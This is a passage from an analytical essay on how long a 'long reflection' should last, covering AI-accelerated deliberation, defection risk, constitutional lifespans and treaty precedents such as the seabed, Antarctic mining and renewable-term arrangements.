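The exception should also cover moral realists who already want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. They could ask an AI system to find out what is right and then act on the answer before they felt its appeal. They would need to trust the AI's philosophy, but they would not need to change their basic values. Most of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured moral realism, though some of them may care less about doing right than about their own projects and families. People who reject moral realism have more reason to insist on a slow reflection, so the right length depends partly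 on whether moral realism is true, which the reflection is supposed to settle.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to make them in time. They should act on the moral facts if there are any. Otherwise they should follow a compromise that works like a parliament, with seats for each moral view in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection.

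The essay's guess is that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and a world nobody deliberately guides less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Handing control to AI would then improve the future more than tenfold if moral realism is false and more than a hundredfold if it is true. But these guesses compare AI control with a future in which people hardly reflect at all, so they don't show that AI control would be better than a long reflection by people with AI advisers.

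Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about strangers by arguing that values will drift over long periods unless someone locks them in, and that every generation already hands power to the next. The essay also suggests that people keep the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of space. This largely answers the complaint that people would have to live in a world built for somebody else.

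It isn't clear how much time handing over to AI would save. The essay sets several conditions, including strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims, stable values that still respond to good reasons, a record of sound decisions in smaller matters such as running a company, and a period in which people make major decisions in consultation with AI. Meeting these conditions takes calendar time because people have to do the judging. The essay is mainly about whether to hand over and gives no date, though its author expects to know fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether the AI's aims are safe.

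Testing for philosophical skill is the hardest condition to meet. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But philosophers disagree about most of the big questions, and their judgements about cases change with the order in which they read them. Their approval would show that an AI system argues well by their standards, but it would be weaker evidence that its conclusions are true. Bentham's Bulldog also says that people should ask the AI whether it has found moral truths or merely views it likes, once they have some assurance of its ability. Whether they can trust its answer then depends on the test that gave them that assurance.

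Handing over to AI systems would also be hard to reverse, since under this plan they would eventually control the legal system. A long reflection is meant to postpone steps that are hard to undo, and MacAskill called a similar plan reckless in 2018. Handing over would therefore end humanity's own reflection early, whatever the AI systems did next.

### Whether thinking time is what people lack

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai argues that people's own flaws are a bigger problem than a shortage of time to think. Dai chose flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI, including being bad at philosophy, being overconfident about it, treating morality as a contest for status, and falling for flattery and plausible-sounding arguments. If Dai is right, faster thinking will mostly produce flawed conclusions sooner. People who are bad at philosophy will also have trouble judging whether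 an AI system is good at it.

Dai is hopeful because people seem to have made progress on these problems over a very long time, for reasons nobody fully understands. Dai wants to protect the conditions that allowed this progress, which may include a variety of people who correct one another's blind spots. A commenter on the post warns that handing much of society's thinking to AI would let a few very productive systems that think alike dominate the discussion.

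A standard result in statistics is that if the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.1, the average opinion of a million of them is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. The errors of a million copies of one AI system would probably be far more correlated than that, so the copies would add a great deal of deliberative labour but do little to correct errors.

Ord replied to Dai that the reflection should ideally take thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound. He is more optimistic than Dai because people have made great moral progress over the past three thousand years, often in terrible conditions. He also expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Speed would make that harder, because a trap that would take a century to develop at the ordinary pace would take about five weeks if everything ran 1,000 times faster.

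Ord added that he had pictured the reflection happening before anyone built superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. People would use narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, and put off superintelligence until they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable. The largest speed-ups would then be unavailable, because they depend on superintelligence. The argument for a reflection lasting months applies only to a civilization that has already built superintelligence and survived.

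### The bottleneck formula

According to Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, deliberation might take thousands of years if human decision-makers insist on doing all of it themselves, or only months if they defer to AI. Most arrangements would fall between these extremes.

Suppose a reflection would take *L* years at human pace. A share *s* of it has to stay at that pace, and the rest runs *k* times faster. (Here *k* is a speed, whereas in the stopping formula it was the yearly loss from waiting.) Then

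clock time = sL + (1 − s)L/k

Engineers use the same relationship, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster part will speed up a whole computer. The table gives the clock time for MacAskill's 10,000 years.

| Share at human pace | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 years | 1,009 years | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 1,090 years | 110 years | 100 years |
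| 0.1% | 1,009 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| None | 1,000 years | 10 years | 4 days |

The reflection can't be shorter than its human part, so once AI is 1,000 times faster than people, speeding it up further saves almost no time unless that part is tiny. With AI at that speed, the reflection lasts about 60 years if becoming takes 50 years of one adult life, which is Torges's lower estimate, and about 310 years if it takes ten generations of 30 years each. Anyone who expects the reflection to be over in months must think either that people need almost no becoming or that they will let AI decide without it.

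The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If they can work at the same time, the clock time is the longer of the two parts. With a 1 percent human share and a thousandfold speed-up, that is 100 years instead of 110. The formula also assumes that people finish all the work, while the stopping formula allows for the possibility that they might do better to leave some of it undone. In the stopping formula's main example, the best length is 440 years. If AI made all the learning 1,000 times faster, the best length would fall to about 1.1 years. In that time the AI systems would do the equivalent of 1,130 years of learning, well over twice as much as people would do at their own pace, because each step of learning would lose so little.

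The result is very different if some moral error can be corrected only at human pace. In the next table, AI corrects the rest 1,000 times faster, and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Share of correctable error that needs human pace | Best length |
|---|---|
| All of it | 440 years |
| Half | 370 years |
| A tenth | 210 years |
| A hundredth | About 1 year |

Delegating nine-tenths of the task to AI only about halves the best length of the reflection. If only a hundredth is left, waiting for people to correct it loses more than it gains, so they should stop when the AI finishes. A short reflection can then be right even if Torges is correct that becoming takes a lifetime, as long as becoming would add very little.

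### Which unit suits which purpose

Clock time is the right unit for physical losses and for dangers from outside. If everyone ran 1,000 times faster, a reflection of 10,000 subjective years would take 10 years of clock time. About 30 galaxies would move out of reach during it, instead of 30,000 galaxies. At Ord's rate of one in a million a year, the risk of natural extinction would be 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent.

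Fatigue and value drift depend on subjective time. So does the danger Hanson fears, that people will grow attached to the reflection, because habits form over the time people experience.

The annual hazard therefore has two parts, one that accumulates with calendar time and one that accumulates with subjective time. Suppose outside dangers carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 per calendar year, and the reflection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going permanently wrong per subjective year. At ordinary speed, the total risk over 10,000 subjective years is about 67 percent. At 1,000 times that speed, the same reflection takes 10 calendar years and the total risk falls to just under 10 percent, nearly all of it from the reflection itself. Someone who counted only calendar years would estimate the risk at about 0.1 percent.

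Dangers from new technology depend on the pace of invention rather than on clock time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. If AI speeds up weapons research as much as moral philosophy, people will face many of the same dangers in a short reflection as in a long one. They would be safer if they could speed up only the philosophy.

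Deliberative labour is the natural unit for how much of the argument people have covered, such as the objections they have answered or the theories they have worked out in detail, but it is a poor guide to how much they have learned. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a 10-million-fold rise in research effort over a decade makes progress only about 30 times faster on average.

A single number of years is ambiguous because each purpose needs its own unit. A proposal for a long reflection should give the calendar length, how fast the participants will run, and how many there will be. A treaty should specify the calendar length, because governments and inspectors can agree on the date but not on how much time a machine has experienced.

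### When some participants run faster than others

Participants may not all think at the same speed. Even if some people moved into software, others would refuse, and AI systems would be faster than both. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, for the slower group, a tenfold speed-up in technology would be like ordinary progress in a world where people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At a thousandfold, they would be awake for one minute a day.

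Conversation between the groups would be difficult. If a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human asked a person running at normal speed a question and got a reply the next day, it would have waited 2.7 subjective years. After ten calendar years, the fast group would have had 10,000 subjective years to develop its own values, and the slow group ten. The fast group would then be the strangers Torges describes, living alongside everyone else.

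The groups would also have to decide how to share power. If 1 percent of 10 billion people ran 1,000 times faster than the rest, that 1 percent would do about 91 percent of the thinking. Giving everyone one vote would leave decisions to a majority that couldn't follow most of the debate, while weighting votes by the amount of thinking done would give the fast minority control. AI systems can also copy themselves, so giving each copy a vote would favour whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that digital minds would eventually outvote people, and regards this as a fair result of giving them rights.

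The fast group could act only as advisers, searching for arguments and presenting the best ones for everyone else to judge. The others would keep control, but the reflection would again go at their pace, and they would depend on whoever summarized the arguments. The fast group could also pause regularly to let the others catch up, but that would lose much of the time saved.

MacAskill told Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin added that this is especially true of dealing with equals, who still push back. Participants who think a thousand times faster than others would hardly be their equals. If MacAskill and Wiblin are right, the participants in a long reflection should think at similar enough speeds to argue with one another. As long as many of them have biological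 brains, the reflection then couldn't finish in months.

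## How long people and institutions keep waiting

A reflection that can't be finished in a matter of months lasts only as long as everyone who could end it chooses to wait, whatever its ideal length. If 10,000 years would be best but people will keep the agreement to wait for only 200, the reflection will last 200 years, and the first group to leave will then do whatever it decides.

### Who would want to leave early

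People who are sure of their values would probably lose patience first. They don't expect to learn anything that would change their minds, and each year brings a risk that everyone else will come to accept something they consider evil. People who were happy to wait at the start could later develop the same motive. If reflection works, it changes opinions, and a group that is losing the argument has more reason to act while it still can.

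Others would leave for gain. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) quote MacAskill's worry that the rule in space will be "seizers keepers", with the first country or company to grab resources holding them indefinitely. They are less worried than he is, because owners can trade and early leads fade. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, and neither dominates its market today. But even if trade eventually spreads ownership of the galaxies, it doesn't remove the motive to go first, because seizers have more to gain if they can sell what they take.

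How tempting it is to leave early depends on what people value. Suppose a group would receive 1 percent of the 20 billion reachable galaxies if it waited, but could try to take half of them by leaving first, and would end up with almost nothing if it failed. A group that values galaxies in proportion to their number should leave if its chance of success is above 2 percent. If value rises only with the logarithm of the number, and failure would leave the group with a single galaxy, it needs a chance of about 83 percent. Totalists have the most to gain from getting the future right, but they therefore also have the strongest motive to seize it once they stop doubting their theory.

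The reflection would also restrict the lives of some people, such as those who want to emigrate to another star or irreversibly alter their minds, for the sake of later generations. Goldstein and Salib suspect that the restrictions would have to be severe. At 3 percent growth a year, an economy becomes over 360 times larger in 200 years, and they doubt that people could spend those years preparing for such change without first blocking it. Banning only a few specific acts would let growth continue, but as people became richer, more of them could afford to break the ban.

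Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone to the agreement, since many people would be giving up short-term gains against their rational self-interest. He also worries that nobody would ever want to stop, in which case force would seem unnecessary. Both could be true of different people, since a comfortable majority might never want the reflection to end and might use force on a restless minority that does.

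Enforcement also gives some people a reason to defect. People who fear tyranny will want to leave if it is strict, and if it is lax, people who fear that a rival will launch first may try to disarm the rival or launch before it does. There may be no level of enforcement at which everyone prefers to stay.

### The chance that nobody leaves

Suppose *n* actors are able to leave, and each has a chance *p* of successfully doing so in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody has left after *T* years is

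(1 − p)^(nT) ≈ e^(−pnT)

The table uses an invented, very low value for *p* of 1 in 100,000. Two hundred actors is roughly one per country.

| Actors able to leave | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | 14% | 1 in 500 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

Doubling the number of actors halves how long the agreement can last at the same level of risk. The most impatient actors also matter far more than the rest. One actor with a 1 percent chance of leaving each year adds as much risk as 1,000 actors who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance.

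Growth makes an early departure more likely. If ten actors can launch a probe and their number stays constant, the chance that nobody has left after 200 years is 98 percent, but it falls to 29 percent if their number grows by 3 percent a year along with the economy. Policing helps a great deal. With 200 actors, stopping 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed raises the chance that nobody leaves for 500 years from 37 percent to 99 percent. Because so much depends on enforcement, Stocker's worry about what it would involve is hard to dismiss.

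Real decisions wouldn't be independent. A rumour that one country was preparing to launch could prompt several others to launch in the same month. For a given average risk, such clustering makes a century without any defection more likely, but the fear that causes it also raises the average risk.

The stopping formula can include the risk of defection in the annual hazard. With 200 actors and no policing, defection adds about 0.2 percent a year. If a defection would lose all of the future's value, this reduces the best length of reflection in the formula's main example from 440 years to about 150. The loss would be smaller if the defectors' values were partly right.

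### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are a useful comparison because they also hold people to limits most of them never chose. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution adopted by an independent state since 1789, including those that failed, and found 792. The average constitution lasted 17 years, half failed by age 18, and only 19 percent reached 50.

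Countries replaced their constitutions 571 times in 12,454 country-years, a rate of about 4.6 percent a year. An agreement would need a failure rate about 29 times lower to have even odds of lasting 440 years, and about 660 times lower to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years. This record suggests that the earlier illustration of how safeguards decay was optimistic in assuming a treaty with a 1 in 1,000 chance of lapsing each year.

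The risk does seem to fall with age. At a constant 4.6 percent a year, only about 10 percent of constitutions would reach age 50, half the share that actually do. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions start to become more stable at about that age, but too few last much longer for anyone to be sure. Even a 165-year-old constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974. If the risk dropped to 1 percent a year from age 50, still only about 1 constitution in 500 would reach age 500.

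The average lifespan of constitutions also differs greatly between regions. In a 2025 survey, the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, 52 in Oceania, and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. In many countries, constitutions written since 1945 have outlasted earlier ones. Elkins and colleagues had found the newer ones more fragile, but their data included Africa, where the average was about ten years. A rich and peaceful civilization might therefore do better than the world average, though even fifty years is far short of the centuries Ord envisions.

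Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, and that the best protection is flexibility. A constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton also attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution to flexibility. It adds that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

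A constitution can survive by changing, but a long reflection's ban on launches would stop being a ban if people amended it whenever it became inconvenient. Presidential term limits are a closer match, since they stop powerful people from doing something they badly want to do. In the years before 2007, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia all obtained amendments that lifted theirs. Mexico's one-term limit, which dates from 1917, has fared better. Its congress relaxed the rule in the 1920s to let Álvaro Obregón run again, but an assassin killed him before he could take office, and the full ban soon returned. Elkins and colleagues attribute its survival largely to the constitution's great legitimacy. A narrow ban can evidently last a century if most people regard it as part of who they are, but Mexico's is one success among several failures.

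### Waiting to share the seabed

International politics offers a closer parallel. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the minerals of the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. Three years later, the General Assembly declared that nobody should exploit them until states had agreed on an international regime. According to Treves's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, a conference ran from 1973 to 1982, and the resulting convention came into force in 1994, 27 years after Pardo's proposal.

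The delegates worked by consensus and treated all the issues as one package, so a state could accept clauses it disliked because it gained more from other clauses. According to the United Nations (2014), they recognized that outvoting the minority would not produce a lasting regime. The method was slow, but it kept states with very different interests negotiating for nine years.

The Law of the Sea negotiations did not keep every country's support. The United States changed its position on the seabed after Ronald Reagan became president, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Industrialized countries got the seabed rules changed by holding out, accepting them only after negotiators rewrote them between 1990 and 1994. The United States has still not joined. One election turned a leading participant against the deal, and a 440-year reflection would span 110 American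 presidential elections.

The wait may now be ending. In July 2026 the body that regulates seabed mining delayed its rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. But a Canadian firm has applied to mine in international waters under American law. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the firm expects an answer by mid-December and that its shares rose 13 percent on the news.

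States have held off for more than half a century, which is encouraging, but probably in large part because mining at such depths wasn't profitable. A ban on interstellar launches would seem just as effective for as long as nobody could build the ships. The American case also shows that an agreement can fail without any signatory breaking it, if a capable country never signed.

### Projects that have lasted for centuries

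People can pursue a purpose for longer than any one of them lives. *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) lists several examples. Builders worked on the Tower of Pisa for 199 years and on the temples of Angkor Wat for about 400. The universities of Bologna and Oxford have operated for nearly a thousand years. Gardeners have tended a bonsai tree, now at Crespi in Italy, every day for a thousand years, and Confucius's descendants have kept up the family's genealogy for 2,500.

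Haqq-Misra thinks such efforts depend on passing leadership and vision from one generation to the next, and on funding that outlasts the founder. Some recent projects have not yet outlasted their founders. An organ in a German church began playing a John Cage piece in 2001 and is due to finish in 2640, but the people who started it are still involved. Haqq-Misra also finds few projects, if any, that have pursued new knowledge for more than a thousand years, as the longer proposals for a reflection would require.

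The list contains only successes, and nobody remembers most of the failures. Suppose people founded 1,000 institutions, each with a 0.5 percent chance of collapsing every year. About seven would still exist after 1,000 years. A historian who studied only those seven might think them nearly indestructible, but each would have a 1 in 150 chance of lasting another thousand years. Some institutions are sturdier than others, so old ones probably have a better chance than this. The census of constitutions is much stronger evidence because it counts the failures too.

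A more basic difference is that a bonsai tree needs one willing gardener in each generation, while a long reflection needs every capable actor to hold back. If 1,000 families each started a tree with the same 0.5 percent annual risk, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that at least one tree reached 1,000 years, but practically no chance that all of them did. Ancient projects are therefore good evidence that people can pass on a purpose, but weak evidence that every capable actor would keep holding back.

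Many of the institutions and traditions that have lasted were useful to the people who kept them going, and being useful to its participants might help a reflection last too. A university teaches its present students, and a genealogy gives the living members of a family some standing. A reflection that offered its participants only the thought of a better future for someone else would be harder to sustain than any of these.

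### What could make people more patient

With longer lives, more of the people waiting could expect to benefit from the reflection themselves. If life expectancy were 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model of AI deployment, about 73 percent of the people who agreed to a 440-year reflection would live to see it end. But old age would no longer remove ambitious leaders from power.

Abundance should weaken the selfish motives for leaving. If 10 billion people divided the reachable galaxies equally, each would get two. Anyone sure of receiving them would have little reason to risk trying to seize more, at least for personal use. A guaranteed share would do less to satisfy totalists, who want as many galaxies as possible, or people who strongly object to what their neighbours might do with theirs.

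A guarantee also settles part of the question in advance. If people later concluded that an equal division was a terrible use of the universe, they would already have promised it. The guarantee works only if people believe that strangers will honour it centuries later. The obvious penalty for leaving early, forfeiting one's share, would not deter anyone who can escape at close to the speed of light and defend what they take.

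Machines might enforce the agreement more reliably than people. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any fixed goal for millions of years. If so, the record of human institutions would be a poor guide to how long a ban could last. But an enforcer that nobody could remove would be a form of lock-in. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the many groups in a free society would agree to create one, since it would need unchallenged military and economic power, which no institution has ever had. A machine that could only stop unauthorized launches would be easier to accept, if people could be confident its powers would stay that narrow.

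New generations could make the reflection harder or easier to sustain, because people born during it never agreed to it but would have grown up with it. Constitutions are most likely to fail at around ages 10 and 35. The second peak may come as the founders' generation gives up power, though this is a guess. The lower risk after age 50 suggests that people eventually keep the rules out of habit, which is also what Hanson fears.

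### Whether it is fair to bind people who never agreed

Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation had no right to bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he calculated from European life tables that most of the adults alive when it was adopted would be dead by then. In practice, only half of constitutions last longer than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. If life expectancy were 1,400 years, Jefferson's reasoning would let a constitution last about 970 years.

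In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues accept that lasting constitutions give later generations less say, but think the benefits usually outweigh this loss. Stable rules give parties, courts and central banks time to develop, and citizens learn when to resist a leader who breaks the rules. This is a good defence of ordinary constitutions, because each generation gets the benefits as well as the limits. It is weaker for a long reflection, where many of the benefits go to people born after it ends.

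A better defence is that ending the reflection binds people too. People born 300 years into the reflection can campaign to lift the ban, but those born 300 years after a launch can't call back the probes, which they never agreed to either. A ban that people can repeal therefore takes less away from later generations than the acts it prevents.

That argument doesn't justify every burden. A person barred for life from something they badly want gets little comfort from knowing that others have kept their options. The case for binding people is strongest when the ban is narrow and life under it is good. It also depends on each generation being free to repeal the ban, so the founders couldn't fairly guard against their successors' impatience by making repeal practically impossible.

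## Fixed terms, open-ended periods and renewable terms

If each generation is to be free to lift the ban, the agreement has to include a way to do so. The founders could set an end date, let the reflection run until it meets some test, or set a short term that participants can extend.

| | Fixed term | Open-ended period | Renewable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the founders guess the length wrongly | The mistake stands | No guess needed, but the test may be wrong | Participants can correct it at the next vote |
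| Danger of never ending | Low, unless people abolish the deadline | High | Depends on who renews and how |
| Incentives near the end | Some stall, others prepare to rush | People who like the reflection block its end | A contest at every renewal |
| Ease of agreement | The impatient get a date, but a long term is hard to sell | Hardest, since nobody knows what they are signing | Easiest to start |

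Nobody knows how fast a civilization would learn during its reflection, so any length set in advance could be wrong by a factor of ten. That favours open-ended periods and renewable terms. But their flexibility also gives people who want to end the reflection immediately, or never end it, more chances to get their way.

### Fixed terms and what follows them

Someone who thinks each year of delay is a serious loss might accept a ban of 200 years but refuse one with no end date. A fixed term also addresses much of Hanson's fear that a small group could block every attempt to end the reflection, because the ban expires without anyone having to agree.

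People may still disagree when the deadline arrives, so the agreement needs a fallback rule for what happens then. Any group that expects more from the fallback than from a compromise can get it by stalling. Suppose anyone may launch once the term ends, and the country with the best ships expects to win 40 percent of the galaxies in the resulting race. If its rivals offer it 15 percent in negotiations, it can raise objections until time runs out, without breaking any rule.

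Dividing the galaxies by population would remove that country's motive, but a country with a fifth of the world's people would stall if its rivals offered it less than a fifth. The founders could instead make the fallback bad for everyone, for example by putting nine-tenths of the galaxies permanently off limits. This would press all sides to agree, but failure would be a disaster. A fallback close to a fair compromise seems safer, even though it gives people less reason to negotiate.

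A known end date also tempts people to leave early. If everyone expects a race on the last day, a group that leaves a year before gets a year's head start, and anyone who foresees this will want to leave two years before. There is also little time left to enforce a rule that is about to lapse.

### Open-ended periods and the test for stopping

An open-ended period avoids a fixed deadline, but people who are comfortable can then postpone the end forever. It therefore needs a test for when to stop. The obvious test is broad agreement on what is valuable, but people may never reach it.

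Another proposal is to continue until new information and other people's arguments no longer change people's views, and until they have answered some key questions, such as how consciousness works. Since people may well neither converge nor stop changing their views, everyone would accept a fallback in advance, such as a rule for dividing resources among groups or a vote whose winning coalition takes control. People who think delay is very harmful could then be sure that the reflection will end, but only if the agreement also specifies when the fallback applies.

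The update test has a sound basis, but updating is hard to measure. Under the stopping formula, people should stop reflecting when another year of thought would add less than it loses, and how much they are still changing their views is a rough sign of how much thought still adds.

Most of the changed answers in Kiley and Vaisey's survey panels were not lasting changes of mind. Counting changed answers would therefore greatly overstate how often people lastingly change their minds, and a reflection that continued until people stopped changing their answers would never end.

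The test could also stop a reflection too soon. American opinion on same-sex relations changed little in the 17 years before 1990. Anyone who took that as a sign that the argument was over would have stopped just before opinion began to shift. Opinion can also keep shifting because of fashion, without any learning.

Once the measure decides something important, people will try to manipulate it. Suppose the reflection continues as long as at least 1 percent of people lastingly change their minds each decade. An organized group with 5 percent of the population could prolong it forever by having a fifth of its members switch answers each decade and start switching back after 50 years. Prolonging the reflection this way, as Hanson fears, would be easier than ending it early by deception. If 3 percent of people were really changing their minds each decade, more than two-thirds of them would have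 to hide it to end the reflection.

An experiment would be less likely to give a false result. The organizers could choose a panel by lot, keep its answers secret, and show the newest arguments to a random half. If the two halves held the same views ten years later, the arguments would have had no lasting effect. But somebody would have to choose the arguments, and the other half would probably hear about any good ones. Like the experiments on deliberation, this one also couldn't show whether the new views were better.

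### Renewable terms and bootstrapping

MacAskill proposes a way to start the reflection without deciding how long it should last. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, which Forethought published in October 2025, he imagines that AI progress is speeding up sharply and that the leading country pauses its most advanced work for one month. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and then a few more. MacAskill thinks a country could keep its lead while pausing alone for this long, but not during a pause of decades. The people deciding on each extension would know more than anyone does now and have better AI advisers.

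His other example is closer to a long reflection. Once someone has built AI that is safe and as capable as people, the leading country invites every other country to a constitutional convention. Delegates have one month to agree on matters such as who gets which resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The process would last as long as necessary.

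MacAskill adds that the depth of reflection could grow in the same way as its length. Leaders who reflected a little might realize they should reflect much more. This is plausible for people who find a question harder than they thought, but others might end the month surer of what they already believed.

Short terms are easy to begin, but it is hard to renew them enough times to make a long reflection. The next table shows how many renewals a reflection would need to last 440 years, the best length in the stopping formula's main example, and the chance of winning them all.

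| Length of each term | Renewals needed | Chance if each has a 95% chance | Chance if each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5,279 | Near zero | Near zero |
| 5 years | 87 | 1% | 42% |
| 20 years | 21 | 34% | 81% |
| 50 years | 8 | 66% | 92% |
| One month, doubling each time | 12 | 54% | 89% |

Monthly terms can't produce a reflection of centuries unless renewal becomes almost automatic, so the terms have to grow. If the first term is one month and each renewal doubles the length, only 12 renewals are needed. But the last term would be 341 years long, and nobody alive at the end of it would have had a say in it.

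MacAskill warns in the same essay that power can grow like this too. Suppose the leaders of a world government can guarantee themselves 10 years in office. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if nobody planned it, the point of no return may come long before anyone has the means to rule forever.

How long the leaders stay in power depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each term, and each term is twice as long as the one before, they have a 35 percent chance of lasting about 10,000 years. If their chance of losing power also halves each term, they have an 81 percent chance of never losing it.

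In Germany, the Enabling Act of March 1933 gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament for four years. By 1937 his party controlled parliament completely, and parliament extended the act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. An expiry date gives no protection once the people it is meant to restrain control its renewal.

Jacob Watts, commenting on a forum copy of Forethought's essay, objected that holding longer and longer conventions, first for a month and then for a year, is itself a gradual lock-in. The 341-year term supports this. Watts also noted that a ruler wants power throughout and so uses each term to help win the next, whereas people who are reflecting may change what they want. There is therefore less reason to expect a pause to keep getting longer by itself. This partly helps a long reflection, since participants who had learned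 enough could stop.

The other reader, OscarD, worried that people who want AI to advance quickly may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope toward a very long one, and that advertising that it can be extended will make them harder to win over. OscarD didn't conclude that supporters should hide the idea. The main advantage of short terms is that they are easy to agree on, but the objection weakens it because opponents can foresee the renewals too. An outer limit might reassure them more than a promise to keep each term short.

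### Who renews, and what happens if nobody decides

In MacAskill's examples, the leading country would extend its own pause, whereas delegates from every country would extend the convention. The first arrangement is quicker, but it lets one government decide how long everyone else waits.

Whoever runs the reflection shouldn't also decide whether it continues, since their jobs depend on the answer. In 1641 England's Parliament secured a law that prevented anyone from dissolving it without its consent. It didn't vote to dissolve itself until 1660, after a civil war and after the army had expelled its members in 1653. A separate assembly that meets only to vote on renewal, with members chosen by lot and barred from later office, would have less to gain from prolonging the reflection. It would still need some way to make the administrators obey a vote to stop.

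The default matters whenever changing course requires a large majority. Suppose it takes two-thirds of voters either to renew a fixed-term ban or to lift an open-ended one. Slightly more than a third can then end the fixed-term ban by refusing to renew it, or keep the open-ended ban by refusing to lift it. When support for the ban is between one-third and two-thirds, the founders' choice of default decides the outcome, perhaps centuries after their deaths.

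A measure meant to be temporary can last if it continues by default. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and to review them by 1990. Any change needed a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries never won, so the ban was still in force when Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. A measure that expires by default can end without its opponents having to win a vote. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

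The default for a long reflection should probably change over time. Early on, the ban should continue unless people lift it, because renewing by mistake wastes one term, while ending by mistake releases ships that nobody can recall. After several centuries, people will have corrected more of their errors and may have grown attached to the reflection, so it should then end unless they vote to continue it.

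### Precedents with dates attached

The US Constitution of 1787 used a fixed term to protect the slave trade from reform. According to the Heritage Foundation, Southern delegates objected that Congress could use its power over commerce to restrict or outlaw the trade. The compromise, as transcribed by the National Archives, barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another article prohibited amending that clause until then.

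Congress passed a ban on importing enslaved people in 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed, according to the National Constitution Center. But the known deadline caused a rush. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 people before it closed. The deadline helped delegates who disagreed deeply to sign the same document, but it postponed only part of their dispute, and slavery itself ended only with a war. Both sides used the final years before 1808 to prepare, as rival groups would near the end of a fixed reflection.

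Antarctica's mining ban is open-ended but has a review date. Members of the Antarctic Treaty spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining, which they concluded in 1988. Australia and France then helped stop it from coming into force and pushed for a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Members signed the ban in 1991, and it took effect in 1998.

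Starting in 2048, any voting member of the Antarctic Treaty may ask for a conference to review the ban on mining. Many people mistakenly believe the ban expires that year, and the World Economic Forum (2018) warned that members could then drop it and start mining. Until 2048, removing the ban takes unanimous agreement. After that, according to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, a guide by a coalition of conservation groups, three-quarters of the voting members would have to adopt a change, all 26 original voting members would have to accept it, and the ban would stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

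If members adopt a change and it hasn't taken effect within three years, any of them can also withdraw from the agreement two years later. Members reaffirmed the ban in 2016, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016). The ban is the best model here for a long reflection, because it continues by default and still gives critics a date on which they can reopen the question. But it is only 28 years old, and mining in Antarctica has never been profitable enough to test it. The confusion over 2048 also shows a risk, since governments that mistake a review for a deadline may prepare for a race.

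The limit on embryo research has begun to constrain researchers. British law has forbidden research on human embryos beyond 14 days since 1990, when nobody could keep one alive in the laboratory that long. Many other countries copied the rule. Researchers can now keep embryos alive that long, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that they destroy them at day 14 because the law requires it.

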